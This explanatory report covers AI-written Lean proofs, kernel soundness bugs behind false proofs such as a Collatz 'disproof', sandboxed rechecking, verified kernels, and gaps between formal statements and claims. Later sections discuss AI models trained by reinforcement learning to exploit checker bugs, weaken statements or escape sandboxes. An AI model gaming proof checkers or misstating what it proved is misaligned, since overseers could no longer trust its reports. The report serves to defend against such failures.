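A machine has now checked a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proof in Lean in 11 days, working largely by itself. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had started a community project in 2024 to do the same, and people expected the project to take years.

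Claude followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so it didn't have to discover one. But it had to write out every step in Lean, including the obvious steps that a paper can skip and the steps in earlier work, which a paper can cite, that nobody had yet formalised. Wiles's paper has 129 pages, and the Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

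In the first attempts, dozens of agents made some early progress but then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic's Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what to prove next. It also stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes checking faster, and describes each theorem in ordinary language so that agents can find and reuse it. Peng gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

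The agents produced about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), including all the failed attempts and reasoning, or roughly 460 for every line of the final proof. Anthropic also describes a much cheaper project that used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days.

Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines to accept the result. Lean checked them, and a separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one already in Lean's community library. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and Buzzard agrees that it makes no further assumptions.

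### A new theorem with its proof attached

Mathematicians already knew that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, but OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow was new. It shows that solutions can "blow up" in finite time. OpenAI published a machine-checked proof in Lean together with the 166-page paper.

Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates how long this formalisation would once have taken. In 2005, two experts estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. Cook guesses that a page of research takes 20 times as long, so 166 pages would take 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours. OpenAI took 17 hours, almost four orders of magnitude less.

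The comparison favours the AI because it counts total hours of labour for humans but only elapsed time for the AI, and many agents can work at once. The factor of 20 is also a guess, but without it the human estimate is still 6,640 hours, about 390 times the AI's time.

| Proof | Who wrote it | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | People | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| One stage of the CertiRocq compiler | AI with human guidance | 6,000 | 94.5 hours |
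| Part of the Move language | A researcher with AI assistants | 39,000 | Under a month |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | AI agents | 13 million | 11 days |
| Tests for 123 libraries | AI | 180 million | A few weeks |

A proof's length is a poor measure of what it achieves. The library proofs are long partly because they concern machine code. A typical one has about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. They also establish much less than the seL4 proof, since a program that doesn't crash can still do the wrong thing. Still, the change in cost is too large for these differences to explain.

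### Where the work goes now

Once proofs are easy to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether "correct" means that it never misuses memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no part of the program can block the others. They also have to decide whether to assume that the computer can run out of memory. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Lim and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own study.

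The model of the program needs similar care, because an AI that writes one by reading the code may describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct grammar but only about 46% for matching the code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by generating each theorem mechanically from the compiled program, though they still had to trust their descriptions of RISC-V and Linux.

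Even with good models, people still have a lot to read. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description whose correctness the proof assistant's kernel can't check. That is 1/250 the length of the proofs, but three times the length of all of seL4.

Each theorem in the library study is about one exact compiled program, so a new version of the library needs a new theorem and a repaired proof. Lim and colleagues say the remaining problems include the number of tokens needed and how to reuse proofs between libraries that share code. Because nobody reads millions of lines of proof, people would also be unlikely to notice if an AI had exploited a flaw in the kernel.

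## Can the proof checker be trusted when an AI writes the proofs?

In 2026, people using AI found several flaws in Lean that let false proofs pass. Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with proofs of their soundness, so how much to trust a checked proof now depends largely on which checks have been run.

### How one flaw can prove everything

A kernel has to check new definitions as well as proofs. Many of these definitions introduce an inductive type, which is defined by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel generates a rule of induction from the definition, and later proofs can use that rule. If the kernel accepts a malformed definition, the rule may be false.

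One false rule can be enough to prove anything. Suppose it lets someone prove both P and "not P". Since P holds, "P or Q" also holds, whatever Q is. But "not P" rules out P, so Q must hold. An AI research assistant that found such a rule could prove "Model M never reveals the secret key K" about a model that prints K in every reply. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which would reveal a false axiom but not a flaw in the kernel.

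### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

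The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's bug concerned nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites these definitions in a simpler form, and part of a definition could disappear before the kernel had checked it. Nanoda did check that part, but the old version omitted a different check. The disproof used an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted and put it in the part that Lean's kernel never checked.

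Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suspects that both bugs were found around the same time because models capable of finding them had just become available. Either way, an out-of-date checker is a poor safeguard, because anyone can look up the bugs that its developers have since fixed.

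There is no sign that the AI was trying to deceive Kumar. Two specialists, Max and Thomas, wrote the forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. In a comment on it, Max writes that Kumar knowingly used the bug to publicise his new company, which relies on Candle, a verified proof checker that Kumar co-wrote. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell it was cheating.

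The disproof depended on metaprogramming, which is writing programs that run inside Lean and construct definitions and proofs. Lean's ordinary front end would have rejected the bad definition, but a metaprogram can send one straight to the kernel. De Moura calls proposals to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. He argues that the kernel must reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

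### The other bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several. Three days before Kumar published, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with a specialised cybersecurity AI and found more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of these.

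Selsam then reported three further ways to prove a contradiction, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in such a way that a later result could depend on the order of the comparisons. Nanoda caught the false proofs that exploited this.
- In some cases where the kernel couldn't classify an expression, it skipped a safeguard instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
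- A counter in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Kernels that don't use this runtime were unaffected.

Lean can report success on a false proof even without a bug in its kernel. The security company Trail of Bits found a fault in the function Lean uses to split text while using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review method. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof beside the blue marks Lean uses to indicate success. In April, *Who watches the watchers* had already described a memory bug in Lean's runtime, which even verified Lean programs depend on.

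Other proof assistants have similar problems. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) mentions a spike in newly found bugs in several of them. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) traces several soundness bugs in Rocq to the way its kernel handles pattern matching in recursive functions, and acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

The kernel bugs that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician working honestly is very unlikely to run into one. They matter when somebody checks a proof from an author they don't trust, as people do when they receive proofs from an AI research assistant.

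### Rechecking a proof away from its author's code

Compiling an AI's Lean files means running the AI's code. That code can change what the word `theorem` does in the rest of the file, or alter the Lean installation on the computer. For proofs that may be malicious, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator, which separates the proof from the code that produced it:

1. A person writes a challenge file, which contains the statement without a proof and imports only trusted definitions.
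2. Lean compiles the AI's files in a sandbox and exports the definitions, statements and proofs as plain data, which can't run as a program.
3. Comparator confirms that the exported theorem matches the challenge and uses only permitted axioms.
4. One or more kernels check the exported proof from the beginning.

This would have stopped Hulin's bug, which required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel. It wouldn't have stopped the Collatz disproof if only the faulty kernels had checked it, because the exported data would still have contained the bad definition.

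Better kernels are therefore also needed. *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro's paper about an independent Lean kernel, lists three ways to guard against bugs: testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing helps least with soundness bugs, because they tend to occur in situations the developer never thought of.

Lean now offers the other two. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. Its `--paranoid` option adds four kernels: nanoda, Carneiro's lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which might make the ordinary version silently give a wrong answer.

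### A kernel with a proof of its own

Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a machine-checked proof of consistency. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Breitner.

Breitner first asked Claude, on 30 July, for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks, it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's community library, but the extra work at every step made it too slow. A verified kernel avoids this extra work because somebody proves once that the checking program never accepts a false theorem, and the program can then run at full speed. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

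"Consistent" has a precise meaning here. Every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which means that people can interpret all of it as facts about sets. Roughly, the interpretation turns each type t into a set [t] and each expression e of that type into a member of the set, so that

[e] ∈ [t]

Lean treats a statement as a type, and a proof of it as an expression of that type. The interpretation maps a contradiction to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof p of a contradiction, [p] would have to be a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche can't accept such a proof.

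This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that mathematicians can translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses. Translating in the other direction requires standard set theory plus "inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Some assumption of consistency is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

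The consistency proof is also somewhat circular, since the official Lean kernel checked it. If Claude's proof had exploited a bug in that kernel, con-leche's guarantee would be worthless. Checking the proof with other kernels can reduce this risk.

Con-leche can also fail if its code is correct but the computer runs it incorrectly. Lean's compiler translates the code into a program that relies on Lean's runtime and a library for arithmetic with large numbers. Lean now rejects older versions of one such library, GMP, because their bugs could make Lean's results unsound. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A false proof that relied on a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime would pass both programs only if Rust had a matching bug, which de Moura considers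 very unlikely.

More verified kernels may follow. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be finished soon. The official version of Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that this work has already found one soundness bug. But the unfinished lean4lean also had the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had copied the relevant part from the official kernel.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers soon had an important proof to check. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely linked to the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

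Andrew Sutherland of MIT recorded the first day of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, but he used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault that Trail of Bits exploited. If the proof's author had been malicious, successful compilation would have been weak evidence that the proof was correct. The independent checks of the exported proof were much stronger evidence. Nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64.

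The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not accept or reject the proof, because they didn't support one of its types. The con-leche run that succeeded used newer code. So a verified kernel can be sound and still fail to check a correct proof.

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. By then, dozens of people had compiled the files and got the same export. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matches Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers had accepted the proof.

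Few AI-written proofs receive this much attention. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a month later nobody had systematically run the recommended tests on that code.

### Are independent checkers worth the burden?

Paulson doesn't think independent checkers are worthwhile. They need a stored copy of the whole proof, which he compares to towing a spare car in case the first breaks down. In the Collatz case, both the proof assistant's kernel and the independent checker failed. As of 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted.

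Paulson also blames the original bug on the design of systems like Lean, which build complicated features such as nested inductive types into the kernel. Isabelle derives these features from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't create a contradiction. This takes much more work, but users have to trust less code. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends the small proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

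De Moura drew the opposite conclusion in his account of the bug, published two days later. He wrote that independent checking still works, because the false disproof needed different bugs in two programs, one of which was out of date. Later evidence mostly supports him. Nanoda caught all the bugs in Selsam's first batch and one of the two kernel bugs in his second. These were deliberate tests, so they don't show how often a second checker would catch a false proof in ordinary use. They do show that it can catch errors the first one misses, which Paulson had not seen happen. Nanoda shared the other kernel bug, so one extra checker may not be enough.

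Stored proofs have another advantage when the author is an AI. An exported proof is only data, so a sceptic can repeat the check without having to run the AI's code again.

Paulson's argument for simpler kernels is stronger, and Lean is moving in that direction. While working on his abandoned checker, Breitner built a tool that constructs all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones. Others are simplifying the logic and designing smaller kernels. But even a very small kernel can have a bug, and *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out that one incorrect inference rule would break the kind of kernel Paulson prefers.

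### Would an AI cheat without being asked?

Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to, only "publicity stunts" that made it look as if one had. This is reassuring, but he can't observe everything that happens when companies train their models.

Max and Thomas worry about training. AI companies can use Lean to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever succeeds. If a model gets a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof, exploiting a bug in Lean earns the same reward as proving the theorem. Training could then produce a model that is good at deceiving both checkers and people. Max thinks this may already have happened, and says it is unclear whether OpenAI was looking for all the Lean bugs it found.

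The two have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone discovers it is flawed. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a misleading statement. Max is betting that this will happen, because AI is improving quickly and training so often produces cheating.

Thomas also expects some AI to cheat, but he thinks experts would notice in time. They can safely load the exported proof and inspect it in many ways, and a cheat that fools the kernel is likely to look odd in at least one of those inspections. For example, writing out the bad Collatz definition as ordinary Lean code immediately produces an error. He is more worried about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, because a model can easily produce 100 million lines.

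### What people still have to trust

Even after all these checks, a proof depends on several things that could be wrong.

| What must be right | What could go wrong | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| The logic and axioms | They contradict each other | The model in set theory, which rests on its own axioms |
| The kernel | It accepts a false step | Several independent kernels, some with proofs |
| The kernel's own soundness proof | It exploits a bug in the kernel that checked it, or proves too little | Other kernels, and people who read its statement |
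| The compiler, runtime and arithmetic library | They run a correct kernel incorrectly | Kernels in different programming languages |
| Comparator and the challenge file | The kernel checks a different theorem, or one with an extra axiom | A second comparison tool |
| The sandbox and operating system | The AI's code escapes and changes the checkers or their results | A fresh check of the exported data on another computer |
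| The hardware | A fault, or an attack that exploits one, changes the result | Repeated checks on different machines |
| The statement and its definitions | They don't mean what people think | People who read them |

People don't have to trust the program that exports the AI's proof. If the exported proof is invalid, the kernels should reject it. If it is valid but proves a different theorem, comparator should detect the mismatch.

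Independence between the other parts is harder to judge when AI writes more of them. Claude wrote con-leche, its soundness proof, and the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI that wanted to deceive people would have a chance to if it supplied both a proof and its only checker, so it helps that people wrote nanoda and the official kernel.

Proof size is becoming a problem too. The exported Riemann proof is 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it. The official kernel, which can use only one thread on the export, was still running when Sutherland last updated his page that day. A Lean proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. At the same number of bytes per line, a billion lines would be about 3.6 terabytes.

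De Moura acknowledges that the current method can't handle projects of this size. He wants a more compact export format and incremental checking, in which a kernel rechecks only what has changed. Incremental checking would save a lot of work, but people would also have to trust the record of what earlier runs had checked.

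## Does the checked statement say what the safety claim says?

In its November 2026 guide to AI-written Lean code, Xena gives an example of a formal statement. Slightly shortened, it is

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false, although it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code because it only defines the statement, without proving it. The statement can be repaired by adding the condition that a, b and c are positive.

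This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement if the checker is sound. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous, because it is easier to prove and Lean gives no warning. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, an AI rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

The guide recommends asking four questions before relying on such code:

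1. **Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?** Somebody has to read both.
2. **Does the code compile?** When Anthropic asked the guide's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
3. **Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A theorem can have Lean's blue marks of success even if it depends on a `sorry` somewhere else, so people also need to have Lean list the theorem's axioms.
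4. **Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?** Running several other kernels makes this much less likely.

Software can do most of the checking for compilation errors, missing proofs and kernel bugs. Checking that the formal statement matches the safety claim requires judging what each one means, and the two can differ even when the proof passes every other check. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind a small AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. AI agents did the reading, so they may have missed other such statements.

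### What the Lean code in OpenAI's papers proves

OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026. OpenAI says its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Three papers, none of which came with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the release's papers differ from their Lean code in subtle or significant ways.

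A correct formal theorem can cover only part of what a paper claims, as with OpenAI's December papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space which matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, so one counterexample disproves it. The Lean theorem states that the conjecture is false, and the proof is complete. But the papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's release notes explicitly exclude this claim from the Lean theorem.

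An AI research assistant's report could easily mix checked and unchecked claims in the same way. Readers would need to know which formal statement, if any, supports each sentence.

### When the statement itself is long

A finite group is a finite collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The simple groups are the ones that can't be broken down further, and the classification of finite simple groups lists them all. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents, under human direction, wrote a Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

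Somebody still has to read the statement, which is only a few lines long but relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the regular families. Xena's author hadn't met anybody who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of new code.

These statements are long because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the concepts they need. Mathlib has over 100,000 definitions, according to Hales, and human experts check them. A claim that uses only those definitions can be short and easy to read. A safety claim also needs definitions of things like a conversation, a tool or a leak, which don't belong in a mathematics library.

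### A "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture

A short statement can also mislead. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version. In effect, it asks only for odd primes p and q such that

(p + q) − n = 0

In ordinary arithmetic, p + q − n = 0 is the same as p + q = n. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero, and 6 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the first equation for every n ≥ 6.

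All six kernels were right to accept the proof, because the statement it proves is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture. When Karazoupis tested 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, they added up to the number only for n = 6.

A safety rule could contain the same trap. Suppose an AI agent has a spending limit, and the specification is

limit − spent ≥ 0

If the amounts are natural numbers, an agent that spends £500 with a limit of £100 obeys the rule, because 100 − 500 = 0. Every other possible agent obeys it too. The correct specification is `spent ≤ limit`.

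### Rules that hold because nothing triggers them

In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So "for every x, if A(x), then B(x)" is true if no x satisfies A. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true.

Suppose the filter that protects the secret key K has this specification:

for every message x, if the filter flags x, then no user receives x

A filter that never flags anything meets this specification. M could then put K in every reply, and a proof assistant would still accept the proof.

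AI systems already produce vacuous statements without being asked to. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, a test of how faithfully AI translates mathematics. The example contains a deliberate error, stating that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One AI translated the claim with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition never holds, and the false claim became provable. All the specially trained translators in the test silently corrected errors in this way, and those best at translating correct statements did it most.

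### How often AI gets the translation wrong

Autoformalisation has become much faster. Hales recalls that people needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. In January 2026, Josef Urban reported that AI had formalised large parts of a topology textbook within two weeks, producing 130,000 lines.

Accuracy hasn't kept up with the compile rate. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% of all its statements were faithful, so about a third of those that compiled meant something else. Using a second AI as a judge helps only partly. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written program specifications.

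Both problems affected a project at Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta had claimed that 56% of the target statements in one book were done, but a user who looked through them couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AIs.

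### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts from an invented textbook passage:

1. The textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation, p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0, has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.
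2. If n exists, this is simple algebra. If the equation has a solution for every natural number, n and r don't exist, and the passage has no faithful translation.
3. For any computer program, somebody can construct an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Asking whether n exists then means asking whether the program runs forever on some input.
4. No algorithm can answer this question for every program. Even a magical device that could tell whether a program stops on a given input wouldn't be enough, because there are infinitely many inputs to try.
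5. More complicated definitions lead to even harder questions, and there is no limit to how hard they can get.

A translator that always returned either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to answer all these questions.

Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't solve the problem, because Lean can accept a wrong translation. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so the smallest n without a solution doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the algebra even though no such n exists.

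The mathematics is correct, but it assumes the translator must always give an answer. A translator could instead give no answer when it is unsure. It could also make the hidden assumption explicit by translating the passage as "if n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1". That statement might be vacuous, but a reader could see what it depends on.

The result also concerns an infinite family of statements rather than any particular one. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, yet Claude proved that 239 particular test programs do. The obstacle is a hard question about numbers, so a human translator would get stuck too. None of this suggests that people can't translate a particular safety claim. Bastounis and colleagues call trustworthy autoformalisation an open problem and say they will publish work on how to design it.

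The argument does show that a research assistant should be able to decline to translate a claim. *From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), a paper on turning language models' output into logic, points out that even if no program can always choose the right reading of a sentence, a program can still list the possible readings. This suggests that the assistant could also list the readings and let a person choose.

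### A proved theorem with an unchecked explanation

A formal statement can match the written claim and have a valid proof even when the written argument is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, which showed that the claim was true but didn't support the original argument.

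They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

OpenAI has still proved the formal theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept this. They argue that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, so mathematicians have to review it, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. The review may be difficult, since Avigad and colleagues call the written proof mostly incomprehensible, though they see little doubt that the result is correct.

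A difference between an assistant's explanation and its formal proof hardly matters to a mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters much more if people act on the explanation. Suppose an assistant proves that M's users never receive the key K, and explains that M's software erases K after each login. If the formal proof actually relies on a filter that blocks K, the explanation may be false. An engineer who believed it might remove the filter to make the system faster, and the proof would no longer apply.

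### How to audit a formal statement

People can check a formal statement in several ways, and each catches different mistakes.

The most direct check is for an expert to read the statement and every definition it uses. An expert who knows that Lean's natural numbers include zero would quickly spot the problem with the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Reading can also reveal that a statement has no content. In February, somebody asked Lean users for comments on a project that compiled and used only standard axioms (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). When Martin Dvořák replaced the names in the main result with their definitions, the result was only that the set of the first ten primes equals itself.

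The Lean Language Reference advises readers to watch for custom notation, which can make a statement look like something it isn't. Some independent checkers can print a statement without custom notation. Checking a statement by reading it becomes less reliable as the number of definitions grows, and few people could read 5,600 lines without missing something.

Test cases take less work. Trying the number 20 exposes the false Goldbach statement, because 3 + 3 isn't 20. For a safety specification, people can collect examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and check whether the specification sorts them correctly. An agent that has spent £500 with a limit of £100 should fail, and if it passes, the specification is wrong.

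Tests can also show whether a formal model matches the real program. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers. The model kept old votes that the real program overwrites. They recommend running a model and the original program on the same random inputs and comparing the results, which could catch such an error. But tests cover only the cases somebody tries, and many statements about infinitely many inputs can't be run.

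People can check more by proving consequences that should follow if the definitions are right. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. A wrong definition would be unlikely to pass both tests.

According to Xena, Axiom's successful proof is by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. If a definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and nobody could have proved it. But the proof is not evidence against a definition that is too broad, because that would make the theorem easier to prove, as happened with the false Goldbach statement. Proofs like Höhn's help here, because they would probably fail if a definition let in too much.

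This method also catches vacuous rules. For the filter that protects K, an auditor can require a second theorem, that the filter flags at least one message. A filter that never flags anything would fail this requirement. The auditor can also require a proof that the filter flags every message containing K, and a proof that an unfiltered model that prints K in every reply would violate the complete specification. Once proofs take little effort to produce, an AI can write dozens of these, and people need to read only the theorem statements.

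Finally, two teams can formalise the same claim separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. A kernel can check that proof, so nobody has to compare thousands of lines by eye. If the versions aren't equivalent, the attempt should fail and show where they differ. For example, proving that Karazoupis's statement is equivalent to a faithful statement of Goldbach's conjecture would require proving the conjecture. For the classification, somebody could try to prove that Höhn's sporadic groups match the ones in Axiom's statement.

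This catches slips that one team makes and the other doesn't. It works less well if both teams use the same AI, which may make the same mistake twice. It also can't detect a misunderstanding that both teams share, such as a definition of "reveals K" that doesn't cover a key written backwards.

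## How is a property of a neural network proved?

A formal claim about a neural network usually has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) has property P

Here f is a trained network whose internal numbers no longer change. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines neural network verification as deciding whether such a claim is true. Testing can't prove the claim, because X usually contains infinitely many inputs, or far too many to try.

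A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. Much verification research uses the function ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without activation functions, the network would be one linear formula and easy to check.

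### Robustness and collision avoidance

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, for a distance δ, if it gives the same label to x₀ and to every input that differs from x₀ by at most δ in each coordinate. For example, if x₀ is a photograph that such a network labels "cat", the label stays the same when the brightness of each pixel changes by up to δ.

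Local robustness is popular partly because it can be specified without defining what makes a picture a cat. This is also its weakness, since a network that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust.

A functional property describes what the network should do, and it can be written when the inputs have a known meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Its designers trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes in total, to replace a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes. Each network receives the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn left or right.

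Engineers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wanted guarantees that covered the encounters nobody had simulated. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a stated range of situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

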